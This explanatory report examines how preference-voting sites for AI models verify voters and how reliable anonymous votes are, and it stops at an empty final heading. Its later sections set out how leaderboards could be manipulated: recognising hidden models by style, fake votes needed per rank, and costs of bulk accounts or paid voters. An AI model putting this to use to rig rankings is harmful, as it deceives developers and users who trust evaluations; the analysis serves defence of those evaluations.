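# Verified accounts or anonymous voters: identity in the collection of human preference data

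## What does it mean to know who gave a preference?

Human preference data record which of two or more AI model outputs a person judged better. Developers and independent evaluators collect these data because much of what people want from a chatbot or an image generator has no single correct answer. No test can mark a condolence letter as correct, but most people can say which of two letters they would rather send. Developers and evaluators use the data to rank models publicly and to train new ones.

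Collectors of preference data differ in how much they know about the people who supply it. An arena is a public website where visitors compare the outputs of unnamed models and vote, and some arenas accept votes from people with no account. Other researchers buy judgements from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through a labour platform and whom the researcher knows only by a number. A few collectors accept votes only from people who have logged in with an existing account elsewhere. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes one such site for ranking generators of 3D objects, where a login with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ties each vote to "a verified user ID". The login does not establish that a real and distinct person stands behind every vote, which matters because of what happens to votes after they are cast.

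### From one vote to a ranking and a reward model

The best-known arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, an academic project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Suppose a visitor asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The site shows two letters side by side, from two models whose names it hides. The visitor clicks on the better one, and the site reveals the names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that a visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models, or press "tie" or "both are bad". Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (November 2026) describes much the same steps. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are unnamed count toward the official rankings.

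To turn a pile of votes into a ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each AI model one strength score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Fitting runs the formula backwards, from votes to scores. Say that A wins 75 of 100 votes against B. The gap between their scores must then be the logarithm of 75/25, which is 1.10. Say also that B wins 60 of 100 votes against a third model, C, which puts B ahead of C by the logarithm of 60/40, or 0.41. Only gaps matter, so C can sit at zero, with B at 0.41 and A at 1.50. The formula now predicts that A would beat C in about 82% of votes, although nobody has compared the two. With dozens of models and contradictory votes no set of scores fits exactly, and the software looks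 for the scores under which the recorded votes are most probable.

Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by one over the probability that the site would show that pair of models, so that frequent pairings do not dominate the result. Nothing in the formula depends on who voted. If one enthusiast for B casts twenty extra votes for it against A, B has 45 wins out of 120 and the gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.51, just as it would if twenty strangers had each cast one. Real rankings are harder to shift, since Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears, but the arithmetic is the same. Whether the number of votes is also the number of people depends on something outside the formula.

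Votes are also used to train reward models, which predict which output people will prefer and so can stand in for voters. The one Arena began using in July 2026 takes a prompt and one answer and returns a numerical score. Arena trained it on millions of pairwise votes so that the answer people preferred tends to get the higher score. To predict a vote between two answers, Arena applies a softmax function to their scores, which for two answers is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry formula. Scores of 2.1 and 1.0, for example, give a 75% chance that a voter will prefer the first answer. The formula now compares scores for individual answers, not for whole models as before.

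Arena uses these machine votes to rank a new model in under an hour, before enough people have voted on it. For models that came out after April 2026, these rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with the rankings from live votes. This is good evidence that the reward model has learned the preferences of Arena's voters, but not of who those voters are, since a model trained on one crowd's votes should predict that crowd's later votes. Developers can also use a reward model in training, by adjusting a chatbot until its answers earn higher scores. Arena's *How It Works* says the company shares some visitor feedback with developers to help them build better models, so a vote on the boiler letter may influence models that the visitor never saw.

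### Six things that "verified user" can mean

The phrase runs together several facts about a voter that can come apart.

- Control of an account: the visitor was able to log in to it. Proof of this is authentication, and it proves nothing else.
- Persistence: today's vote carries the same code as last month's vote from the same account. Such a code is a persistent identifier. Data that carry codes in place of names are pseudonymous, because anyone who holds them can still link one account's votes to each other.
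- One account per person: nobody votes under a second account. A person or company that poses as many voters by running many accounts carries out what security researchers call a Sybil attack.
- A human at the keyboard: a person, and no program, read the answers and chose.
- A known legal name.
- A relevant qualification: the voter is in a position to judge, for example because they know the law that the two answers discuss.

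Knowing who gave a preference can mean knowing which account it came from, whether the voter is human, their legal identity, their expertise, or how carefully they vote. Knowing one of these facts doesn't establish the others. A script can control an account for years, and a person whose passport a company has inspected may know nothing about chemistry. A chemist may vote carefully from a library computer without any account. The common ways of admitting voters provide different combinations of these facts.

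| Way of admitting voters | Control of an account | Persistence | One account per person | Human at the keyboard | Legal name | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No login, nothing stored | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Browser or network address | No | Until it changes | No | No | No | No |
| Email address | Yes, of a mailbox | Yes | No | No | No | Weak hint, if a university or firm issued it |
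| Login through another platform | Yes | Yes | No, but each extra account takes effort | No | No | No |
| Crowd platform's number | Yes | Yes, on that platform | As far as the platform enforces it | No | Possibly known to the platform, hidden from the researcher | Only if the platform or researcher screens for it |
| Identity document | No, unless tied to an account | Yes, if the collector keeps a code for it | Nearly, if the collector compares documents | Only at the moment of a live check | Yes | No |

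An IP address, which identifies a device or a whole local network on the internet, is the weakest of the identifiers, and Arena's early research relied on it. Chiang and colleagues treated each address as one user when they looked for suspicious voters. But everyone in an office may share one address, and a person who leaves the office with a phone gets a different one. Their paper reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. The site was open to everyone, so these users were probably also counted by address. If so, the true number of people could be higher or lower.

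Identity documents are at the other end of the range, and collectors of preference votes show little interest in them. Arena, for example, doesn't ask for them at sign-up. Its *Privacy Policy* does mention extra documentation and outside identity-verification services, but for residents of certain US states who exercise their legal rights over the data Arena holds on them. A document provides a name, which a ranking doesn't need, and doesn't establish who is using the account a week later. Some researchers have proposed credentials, known as proof of personhood, that would certify one account per person without revealing a name.

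Logins help least with establishing a voter's qualifications, which are sometimes what a collector most needs to know. Ebert reports that on 3D Arena, generators that add surface colour and pattern to their objects are rated 144 points higher than those that leave them bare, and that voters in general favour visual appeal. Professionals who animate 3D objects instead insist on a clean mesh, an orderly grid of polygons under the surface. Ebert interprets this contrast as a gap between what people say they want and what they choose, but it could equally be a gap between two groups, if most voters have never had to animate anything. The site cannot use Hugging Face logins to determine which explanation is right, because they are not a reliable indication of a voter's occupation.

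Arena has tried to capture expertise by selecting hard questions instead. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in November 2025 it introduced an expert ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts with the most depth and specificity. Someone who asks a hard question about tax law probably knows some tax law, but students also paste in exam questions, and selecting prompts this way doesn't separate them from tax lawyers.

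### What happens in a login through another platform

Buttons such as "Continue with Google" use the OAuth protocol, usually with an extension named OpenID Connect, which adds a statement about who logged in. Details vary by provider, but the usual sequence is as follows.

1. The visitor clicks the button. The site redirects the browser to a page that belongs to Google, and attaches its own registration code, the address to which the browser should return, and a list of the data it would like to have.
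2. On Google's page the visitor types a password or confirms on a phone. Someone who is already logged in to Google may skip this step. The site that wants the login sees none of it.
3. Google shows the name of the site and the data it has asked for, typically a name, an email address and a profile picture. The visitor consents or turns back. On later visits this page often does not appear.
4. Google sends the browser back to the site with a one-time code that expires quickly. The site's server passes the code to Google, along with proof that the request really comes from the site, and gets a token in return, a short piece of data that carries Google's digital signature.
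5. The site checks the signature and reads the token. In it is a stable code for the account, the "subject identifier", which stays the same even if the visitor changes the name or email address on the account. If the site has met the code before, it opens the existing record. Otherwise it creates a new one. Votes from then on go under that record.

The site now holds a signed statement that somebody at this browser was just able to open a particular Google account. Under Arena's policy, it may also hold a username, a profile picture and other account information, depending on the visitor's Google settings, and Arena may pass personal information back to the service that handled the login. Arena may also log any visitor's IP address, device identifiers and rough location, among other data.

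The site never receives the password, and it can't tell from the login whether the name on the profile is real or whether the same person has other accounts with the same provider. Google might suspect duplicate accounts from phone numbers or shared devices, but the token has no field for reporting this. The login also doesn't show who cast the votes that follow it. Arena users remain logged in across sessions, so a single login can be followed by weeks of voting by any person or program using that browser.

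A login through another platform therefore shows that a voter controls an account and allows that account to be recognized over time, but it doesn't ensure that each person has only one. It does make fake voters harder to create, because each one needs another account with the provider. How much harder depends on the provider's sign-up checks. Consistent with this, Ebert claims that the Hugging Face login "mitigates" automated voting and large-scale manipulation. The paper also reports 99.75% "user authenticity", but that figure comes from a separate statistical test on voting patterns, which flagged 31 accounts.

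Persistent accounts are still useful. They let Ebert calculate that the 8,096 users of 3D Arena cast a median of 8 votes each, and that only 3.7% of them cast more than 50. Ebert takes this as a sign of broad engagement, without a few "super voters" who dominate the result. That is right about accounts, but it follows for people only if hardly anyone has several accounts. One person who cast eight votes on each of ten accounts would appear in these figures as ten typical users.

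### Arena's account rules in 2026

Arena has never closed its main text ranking to people without accounts. On a help page dated April 14, 2026, Arena gives these examples of what needs a login:

- Direct mode, where the user chats with one chosen model
- Side by Side mode, where the user picks the two models to compare
- Image Arena
- Video Arena

The list does not include battles between unnamed text models or reading the leaderboards. Logged-out visitors have lower usage limits.

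Opening an account takes either a Google login or an email address. Users who sign up by email must click a link that Arena sends them, and they cannot use a temporary address. A full name is optional. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* forbids second accounts, shared accounts and accounts under a false identity, as well as automated access, bad-faith votes and payment for votes. Users agree to these rules, but the sign-up steps include no visible check for a second account. The help page also warns that users cannot merge accounts, which suggests that some people have more than one.

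The rules have changed little since April. In June Arena introduced a daily usage limit for all users, logged in or not. By August it was experimenting with a daily balance of credits, but battles in the text and coding arenas, which produce ranking votes, don't use them. Arena's *Product Changelog*, which runs from May to late October 2026, lists no change to who needs an account. In mid-November Arena's home page still opened for logged-out visitors with Battle mode selected and an invitation to sign up beside it.

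One change since April does alter the mix of voters. In March, Arena began turning 10% of Direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and on May 12 it began counting the resulting votes. Direct mode requires a login, so these votes come from account holders, whereas anyone can vote in an ordinary text battle. Arena says the change provides more votes and steadier rankings, and does not mention identity.

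Accounts matter more in the video rankings. Arena lets only logged-in users generate videos, and at one point limited them to two a day. People in its Discord chat community could once vote on videos that others had requested, but since the move to the website, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote on the results. Each vote therefore comes from the person who wanted the video, which is arguably more important for ranking usefulness than knowing that person's name.

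### How seven collectors compare

Other projects have made different trade-offs. 3DGen-Bench is similar in scope to 3D Arena but relies on a closed group of expert annotators, and by Ebert's count it had 13,800 votes to 3D Arena's 123,000. Music Arena applies the arena format to music generators, and SciArena applies it to answers about scientific literature. Contributors to Tournesol, a volunteer project, compare YouTube videos rather than AI models, but the project has also had to decide who may vote. PRISM is a research dataset of conversations between crowd workers and language models.

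| Collector | Who gives the judgements | What ties a judgement to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) | Any visitor for text battles; account holders for images and video | Network address and device data, plus a Google or email account for those who log in |
| 3D Arena | Anyone with a Hugging Face account | A stable account code from the Hugging Face login |
| 3DGen-Bench | A closed group of expert annotators | Selection by the organisers |
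| Music Arena | Visitors to a public website | No account; browser or network data at most |
| SciArena | Researchers, for the votes in its first published ranking | Recruitment by the organisers, with a view to research experience |
| Tournesol | Registered volunteers | An email account, with more trust for addresses at certain institutions |
| PRISM | 1,500 crowd workers in 75 countries | A platform number, plus a questionnaire about the worker's background |

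The collectors cannot be ranked on a single scale from lax to strict. PRISM's researchers did not need participants' names, but they know each participant's age group, country and stated views on how a chatbot should behave, so they can compare choices across groups. 3D Arena's operator describes its login as verified, but could not tell from the login alone whether voters are mostly animators or mostly people who like looking at 3D objects.

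## How reliable are votes from anonymous visitors?

Requiring a login can improve a ranking only if something is wrong with the votes people cast without one. Researchers have found honest mistakes, careless voting and rankings that depend on a handful of votes, but a login would do less to fix these problems than one might expect.

### Do visitors and experts pick the same answers?

Chiang and colleagues, who created Chatbot Arena, checked its visitors' votes for their 2024 paper. They randomly drew 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. They gave the prompts and answers, without the models' names, to Berkeley graduate students, whom the paper calls experts. The students had to check facts with a search engine and usually spent three to five minutes on each battle.

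| Who agreed with whom | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

The experts mostly agreed with each other somewhat more than with the visitors, although on the second pair expert 2 agreed with the visitors more often than with expert 1. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the experts' disagreements to prompts that have no right answer, and most of the remaining gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

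These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the models in each pair were so unevenly matched. Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles, and expert 1 did so in 89.4%. Two people who chose at those rates without reading the answers would both pick GPT-4-Turbo in 73% of battles (0.812 × 0.894) and both pick Llama in another 2%. They would agree about 75% of the time, slightly more than the 73% agreement between visitors and expert 1. This calculation treats every vote as a win or a loss, and allowing for ties would probably lower the 75%. Even so, 73% agreement on such an uneven pair is weak evidence that visitors judged individual answers carefully.

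The check is better evidence about the ranking. Visitors and experts put GPT-4-Turbo well ahead in both pairs, but its lead was smaller among visitors. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, visitors gave GPT-4-Turbo 76.3% of the wins, while the experts gave it 82.5% and 89.4%. Honest mistakes should have roughly this effect, because a visitor who overlooks an error gives the worse answer a win. The worse answer usually comes from the weaker model, so the gap shrinks while the order stays the same. Comparing two models of nearly equal strength would have been a harder test, and first place on a leaderboard often depends on such a comparison.

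Good agreement in a random sample of 160 votes would not rule out hostile voters. If someone had slipped 300 dishonest votes into the roughly 240,000 that the site had collected by then, the sample would contain 0.2 of them on average. Dishonest votes can also all favour one model, whereas honest mistakes are spread over many.

### How much do careless votes move a ranking?

Arenas attract visitors with free use of good models but offer them nothing extra for a thoughtful vote. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated some of these visitors voting without caring which answer is better. They treated the ranking from about 55,000 published Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models as the true one. They then replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones and checked where three arbitrarily chosen models ranked.

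At 10%, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st. At 1%, only the Mistral model moved, by two places.

Random votes split evenly between two models on average. If model A would win 75% of its battles with B on genuine votes, and a tenth of the votes are random, A still wins 72.5% (0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 50%). The gap between their scores falls from 1.10 to 0.97, and A stays ahead. But models in the middle of a long table are often much closer together, so chance can decide which of two neighbours ranks higher. Chance has more effect on the three test models because together they appear in fewer than 10% of the votes. It would also explain why Llama-2-13b-chat lost two places at 5% and gained five at 10%. The results give a single rank for each share and no range, so a repeat of the simulation might produce smaller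 or larger shifts.

We can't tell from the simulation how far careless votes distort the real ranking, because nobody knows how many visitors are careless. Zhao and colleagues say they have no way of estimating the number. The votes they started from must already have included some careless ones, so they measured only the effect of adding more.

Careless votes are also hard to identify afterwards, because careful voters disagree with each other too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science undergraduates to assess answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across five aspects of the answers and four pairs of models. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Deleting every vote that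 disagreed with the majority would therefore also delete many honest votes.

### Why can two votes decide first place?

A ranking can depend on very few votes even when none of the votes are careless. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that deleting as few as two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes could change the top-ranked model.

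Testing the removal of every combination of votes would take far too long, so researchers estimated how strongly each vote affects the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the whole ranking to confirm that the order had changed. Because of this check, every change the method reports is real, though it can miss others.

In both of the removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Without these losses, it rose from second place to first, past another version of GPT-4. Upsets like these have a large effect on scores in a Bradley–Terry model. Each vote pulls on a model's score by the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of winning. For a model with a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls the score up by 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one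 upset cancels nineteen expected wins. The two visitors may have pressed the wrong button, or GPT-4 may have given bad answers.

The study mainly shows that the two leading models were extremely close. It searches tens of thousands of votes for the few that most affect the ranking, and deleting two votes at random would almost never change first place. Nobody tampered with these votes, and the study doesn't measure how easy tampering would be.

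Anonymity doesn't seem to be the cause. Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other data, some of which involve no voters. In the results below, Vision Arena is an offshoot of Chatbot Arena for questions about images, Search Arena is an offshoot for models that search the web, and MT-bench is a fixed set of 80 questions.

| Data | Who or what decided each comparison | Removals that changed first place | Share of the data |
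|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | The final score | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | A language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | A language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball ranking is more fragile than two of the visitor rankings, although nobody disputes who won the games. The MT-bench ranking is the least fragile, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because its judges are experts. But it is almost as robust when a language model is the judge. The questions probably matter more than the judges' expertise, because the benchmark's designers wrote them to separate strong models from weak ones. The small number of models ranked, only six,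 may also matter more.

More votes help because each one then has less effect on the result. The 57,477 votes were under 3% of the two million that Chatbot Arena had collected by October 2024, according to Zhao and colleagues. But if people like two models equally, neither collecting more votes nor requiring voters to log in can produce a clear winner.

### What can a site filter without accounts?

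By 2024 Chatbot Arena was using bot detection from Cloudflare and Google, and it limited how many votes a network address could cast in a day. Zhao and colleagues objected that such measures do more to stop bots than to separate good votes from bad ones. Chiang and colleagues had also tried a statistical test that flags addresses whose votes differ too much from other people's. They ran it on 25 users who had plainly misused the site, for instance by typing "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 13 of the abusers and one ordinary user, and missed the other 12 abusers.

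More recent sites also look at how long people take to vote. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where visitors compared chatbots that AI agents had trained. The site ran for four days in October 2026, online and at a conference in San Francisco, and later reopened for two days with improved chatbots. The organisers counted a vote only if the voter had taken long enough to read both answers. If most of the votes from one browser failed this test, they threw out all of that browser's votes. They also removed votes they considered noisy and did not count their own.

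In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes (77%) were kept. In the second, which included a short extra round between three leading models, 1,319 of 1,444 (91%) were kept. One possible reason for the difference is that some first-round voters were at a conference, where people may hurry through a demonstration.

The organisers also planted attention checks, battles in which one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of 102 in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. Someone choosing at random would fail about half of these checks, so probably few voters were doing that. Yet the filters rejected almost a quarter of the first-round votes. Many of the rejected votes may have come from people who skimmed the answers, which is enough to notice an off-topic answer but not a wrong date several paragraphs in.

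A login would strengthen the filter that relies on voters' records, because a careless voter would need another account, rather than just another browser, to escape a bad record. The reading-time test works just as well without accounts.

Filtering also does not fix a shortage of votes, as Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) found in *SlopBench*. Their site shows visitors two pieces of AI writing and asks which is sloppier, meaning stiffer and more repetitive. It checks that visitors are human, sets a minimum reading time and uses a stored, scrambled version of the network address to limit how often one visitor can vote.

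In one study of 18 models, each model had been in only 142 to 181 recorded comparisons. To test whether the ratings reflected real differences, the researchers simulated votes on 18 equally sloppy models. Fifteen of the real ratings fell within the range that contained 90% of the simulated ones, so the votes provided little basis for distinguishing the models. Part of the problem was the rating formula, which gives the latest votes a large influence no matter how many came before. Changing the formula and collecting more votes would both help, and neither requires identifying the voters. The researchers estimate that with a Bradley–Terry model, about 4,500 balanced comparisons would reduce the standard error of each rating to 16 points, from about 27 with the current number of votes.

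### Do names or expertise make better votes?

The most direct way to test whether real names make votes more reliable would be to compare anonymous and named votes on the same material. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close in *3DGen-Bench*. They collected 8,045 votes from anonymous visitors on generators of 3D objects, and separately hired 47 annotators who had to vote under their real names, to make them more accountable. Both groups judged the objects by the same five criteria, including the plausibility of the shape and the quality of the surface.

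The paper lists exact scores for the named annotators. MVDream leads the generators that work from text, with an average of 1,178 points, and Wonder3D leads those that work from images, with 1,304. The paper shows the anonymous visitors' scores only in a chart and gives no figure for how closely the two rankings agree.

Even a clear difference between the rankings wouldn't have shown that anonymity was the cause, because the groups differed in many other ways. The annotators earned $6 an hour, followed detailed guidelines and received regular feedback. They judged pairs that the organisers had selected to keep the data balanced. For just over half of the batches, two annotators worked separately on the same pairs, and the organisers looked for conflicts between them. The organisers also compared some votes with their own and watched for annotators who pressed "tie" or "both bad" suspiciously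 often. Any of this could have improved the votes even if the annotators had been anonymous. Zhang and colleagues call the annotators experts and describe how they instructed and supervised them, but don't say what the annotators knew about 3D design.

SciArena, the arena for scientific literature, is more informative about expertise because its organisers chose voters for their knowledge. For the first round of voting, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training.

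A second researcher with a similar background then judged 400 of the comparisons again. The two agreed in 82% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76, which is far more agreement than chance would produce. Agreement was highest in healthcare, at 87%, and lowest in the humanities and social sciences, at 78%. When researchers judged some of their own comparisons again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. This shows that their preferences were stable, though a person can also be consistently wrong.

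SciArena also accepts votes from the public, after the same kind of statistical test that Chiang and colleagues devised. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 150 of these votes and considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 defensible and 12 wrong. They couldn't judge the remaining 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough. The results aren't directly comparable with the 82% above, since the reviewers were grading other people's votes instead of casting their own. But they do show how much judging the votes depends on specialist knowledge, which even the site's builders sometimes lacked.

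The effect of expertise is clearest in how voters treat citations. On Search Arena, supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning (a coefficient of 0.29 in the ranking formula), and irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). SciArena's voters also rewarded supporting citations (0.16), but they penalised irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.15). They also favoured long answers less, with a coefficient of 0.14 for length against 0.33 on Search Arena.

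The voters' knowledge may not explain the whole contrast between the two sites, because the questions also differ and SciArena strips most formatting from the answers. Requiring a login could help Search Arena identify accounts that repeatedly favor answers with irrelevant citations, but it wouldn't give voters the time or knowledge to check those citations.

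## How much does a required login raise the cost of fake votes?

A login is more useful against deliberate cheating than against carelessness, because a cheat needs another account to pose as each extra voter. How much this helps depends mostly on what an account costs and how many votes the site accepts from each one.

### Why one person can pose as many

The classic argument about Sybil attacks comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), two decades before AI rankings. It concerns peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a system might keep copies of a file on five computers in case one fails or its owner cheats, but the copies give no protection if all five are really one computer using five names.

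A computer in such a network can identify the others only from their messages. If no trusted authority vouches for them, it can test them itself or rely on checks by members it has already accepted. Douceur showed that both methods fail.

To prove that two names belong to two computers, the tester has to set a task that one computer could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in a short time. But the task must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with a hundred times that computer's power can pass as a hundred members. The tester must also test everyone at the same moment, or an attacker can use one machine to pass under any number of names, one after another.

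Vouching has a similar weakness. If three accepted members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three false names accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can exploit the rule if members run their tests at different times. In a network of 300 honest members, the attacker could present a different name to each group of three and get 100 names accepted.

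Douceur concluded that without a central authority to match identities to real participants, a Sybil attack is always possible except under conditions that no large system could meet. An open arena has the same problem. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, is a test of the kind Douceur describes, and one person can solve a thousand in a row.

A login through Google or Hugging Face doesn't quite supply the missing authority, because Douceur's authority has to vouch that each participant has only one identity, and these companies don't. Douceur also warned against unknowingly relying on someone else's identity checks, because a change made for unrelated reasons can remove the protection. The paper's example is a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, which would have undermined systems that used addresses to tell computers apart. An arena with a Hugging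 Face login likewise depends on how strictly Hugging Face checks new accounts.

### How many votes does an attack need?

False votes are useful only to someone who knows which answer comes from which model. Hiding the names gives limited protection, because models have recognisable writing habits. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple software to identify a chosen model's answers. For most of the 22 models tested, it was right more than 95% of the time. A developer promoting its own model has an easier task, since it knows that model best. Image rankings have the same weakness, according to *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025).

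Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated how many votes an attack would take, starting from 1,670,250 real Chatbot Arena votes by 477,322 users. They added votes from a simulated attacker and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles. The attacker voted for the target model whenever it seemed to be one of the two on screen, and otherwise left without voting. They call every battle the attacker starts an interaction, whether or not it ends in a vote.

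Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, as it did for six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models. The exceptions were raising the fourth model to third, which took 1,236 votes, and pushing the third model down to fourth, which took 3,125. The third model had 77,509 votes, far more than any of its neighbours, so each new vote had less effect on its score. Models with few votes are easier to move. The model in last place, which had 2,443 votes, rose four places with 381 fake votes, while raising the fifth model four places to first took 3,127.

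Raising the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes but about 45,000 interactions. The simulated ranking had 129 models and each battle involves two of them, so the target appears in 1.6% of battles. Arena's real sampling is less even. Under its evaluation policy, new and leading models may appear more often, and an attacker is most likely to care about these models. If the target appeared twice as often, the attacker would need about half as many interactions.

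The figure of 696 votes is probably too low, because software with a 5% error rate would also wrongly detect the target in about 2,200 of the battles where it was absent, and the attacker would vote in those too. These mistaken votes would be spread over the other 128 models and so would do little to weaken the attack, but a real attacker would cast several times as many votes as the paper reports. The number of interactions, which determines the cost, would stay the same.

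### What would it cost?

Huang, Nasr and colleagues put the cost of an attack into a formula:

total cost = (N/m, rounded up) × price per account + N × price per action + fixed cost

N is the total number of actions the attack needs. The site allows m actions per account, so the attacker needs N/m accounts. The price per action is whatever the attacker pays for each battle, such as a fee for solving a CAPTCHA. The fixed cost is what the attacker pays to learn to recognise the target. The researchers estimated it at $440 at most, nearly all for sample answers from about 30 models.

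Without defences, an attacker can use one account for every action, and each action costs almost nothing, so the attack costs about $440. The estimate leaves out the defences that Chatbot Arena already had.

With a limit of 50 actions per account, the attack that took 45,000 interactions would need 900 accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives an idea of what these might cost. Many websites text new users a code to check that they have a phone, and a grey market sells these checks in bulk to people who want fake accounts. The university's researchers track daily prices for more than 500 platforms in an index called COTSI, and its *Methodology* puts a typical check at around 50 cents.

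The table below applies the formula to a range of prices. The first four are Cambridge averages for the year to July 2025, and using them for Google or Hugging Face accounts is an assumption. The $20 price is hypothetical. Another assumption is that actions are free.

| Assumed price of one account | No limit (1 account) | 50 actions each (900 accounts) | 10 actions each (4,500 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
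| $0.08 (Meta, worldwide) | $440 | $512 | $800 |
| $0.26 (all platforms, United States) | $440 | $674 | $1,610 |
| $1.02 (WhatsApp, worldwide) | $441 | $1,358 | $5,030 |
| $4.93 (all platforms, Japan) | $445 | $4,877 | $22,625 |
| $20 (hypothetical) | $460 | $18,440 | $90,440 |

A required login adds almost nothing to the cost of fake votes if each account can vote without limit, even at $20 an account, because the attacker needs only one. When votes per account are limited, the price of an account matters a great deal. Accounts that cost a few cents still add little unless the limit is strict.

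Accounts probably cost more in practice than these averages suggest. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts worked with one large seller, although over 90% worked with another. At the 21% rate, a buyer who had to pay for failed attempts would pay about $1.24 for each working account instead of $0.26. After passing the phone checks, the attacker also has to run hundreds of accounts without making it obvious that they belong together. But an attacker only needs the cheapest kind of account the site accepts. If a site takes either a Google login or an email address, making Google accounts more expensive won't deter anyone who can get email addresses for less.

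In 2025 Huang, Nasr and colleagues listed a login among the defences that Chatbot Arena was then introducing. Arena's text battles are still open to logged-out visitors, though, so an attacker has to get past bot detection and usage limits but doesn't have to buy accounts.

### Limits per day and limits per account

The table treats the limit as a lifetime total, but sites more often set daily limits. With a limit of 50 actions a day, 30 accounts could complete 45,000 interactions in 30 days. At $0.26 each, the accounts would cost $7.80, instead of $234 under a lifetime limit. A daily limit therefore slows an attacker more than it raises the price. It is more useful against someone in a hurry, for example because a rival has just released a model, than against someone who can wait.

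A strict lifetime limit works better but also affects honest voters. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on normal use, such as the median user's activity. A lifetime limit of 8 actions, the median that Ebert found on 3D Arena, would force the attacker to obtain 5,625 accounts. At $0.26 each, these would bring the total cost of the attack to about $1,900. The limit would also cut off many of the site's most active voters, in addition to those who leave when they see a login page.

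Making each action more expensive can add more to an attacker's costs than making accounts more expensive. At an assumed price of a fifth of a cent each, solving 45,000 CAPTCHAs would add only $90. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues also propose rejecting or giving less weight to prompts that someone has used before. Their software learned to recognise models from the answers to particular prompts, so an attacker would have to prepare for each new prompt separately, at an estimated $2.20 each. Over 45,000 interactions this comes to $99,000, which is more than any figure in the table, and this defence requires no login.

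That estimate now looks too high. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) identified models from their answers to ordinary prompts written by real users. Their method was correct more than 80% of the time for models with public weights. For models available only through a developer's service, a simpler method was correct about 40% to 50% of the time, which was still better than chance. An attacker who can recognise a model from any answer doesn't have to pay $2.20 for each new prompt.

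Attackers can also pay real people to vote, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues admit that a site could hardly stop someone with enough money from hiring many of them. If each interaction took a minute, 45,000 would take 750 hours. At $6 an hour, which is what 3DGen-Bench paid its annotators, the wages would be $4,500, or $5 for each of 900 people with their own accounts. Once fake accounts cost more than that, hiring people is cheaper. The calculation leaves out the trouble of recruiting 900 people and the risk that one of them tells somebody, but it suggests that even a perfect check for duplicate accounts could raise the cost only so far.

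### Attacks that need fewer votes

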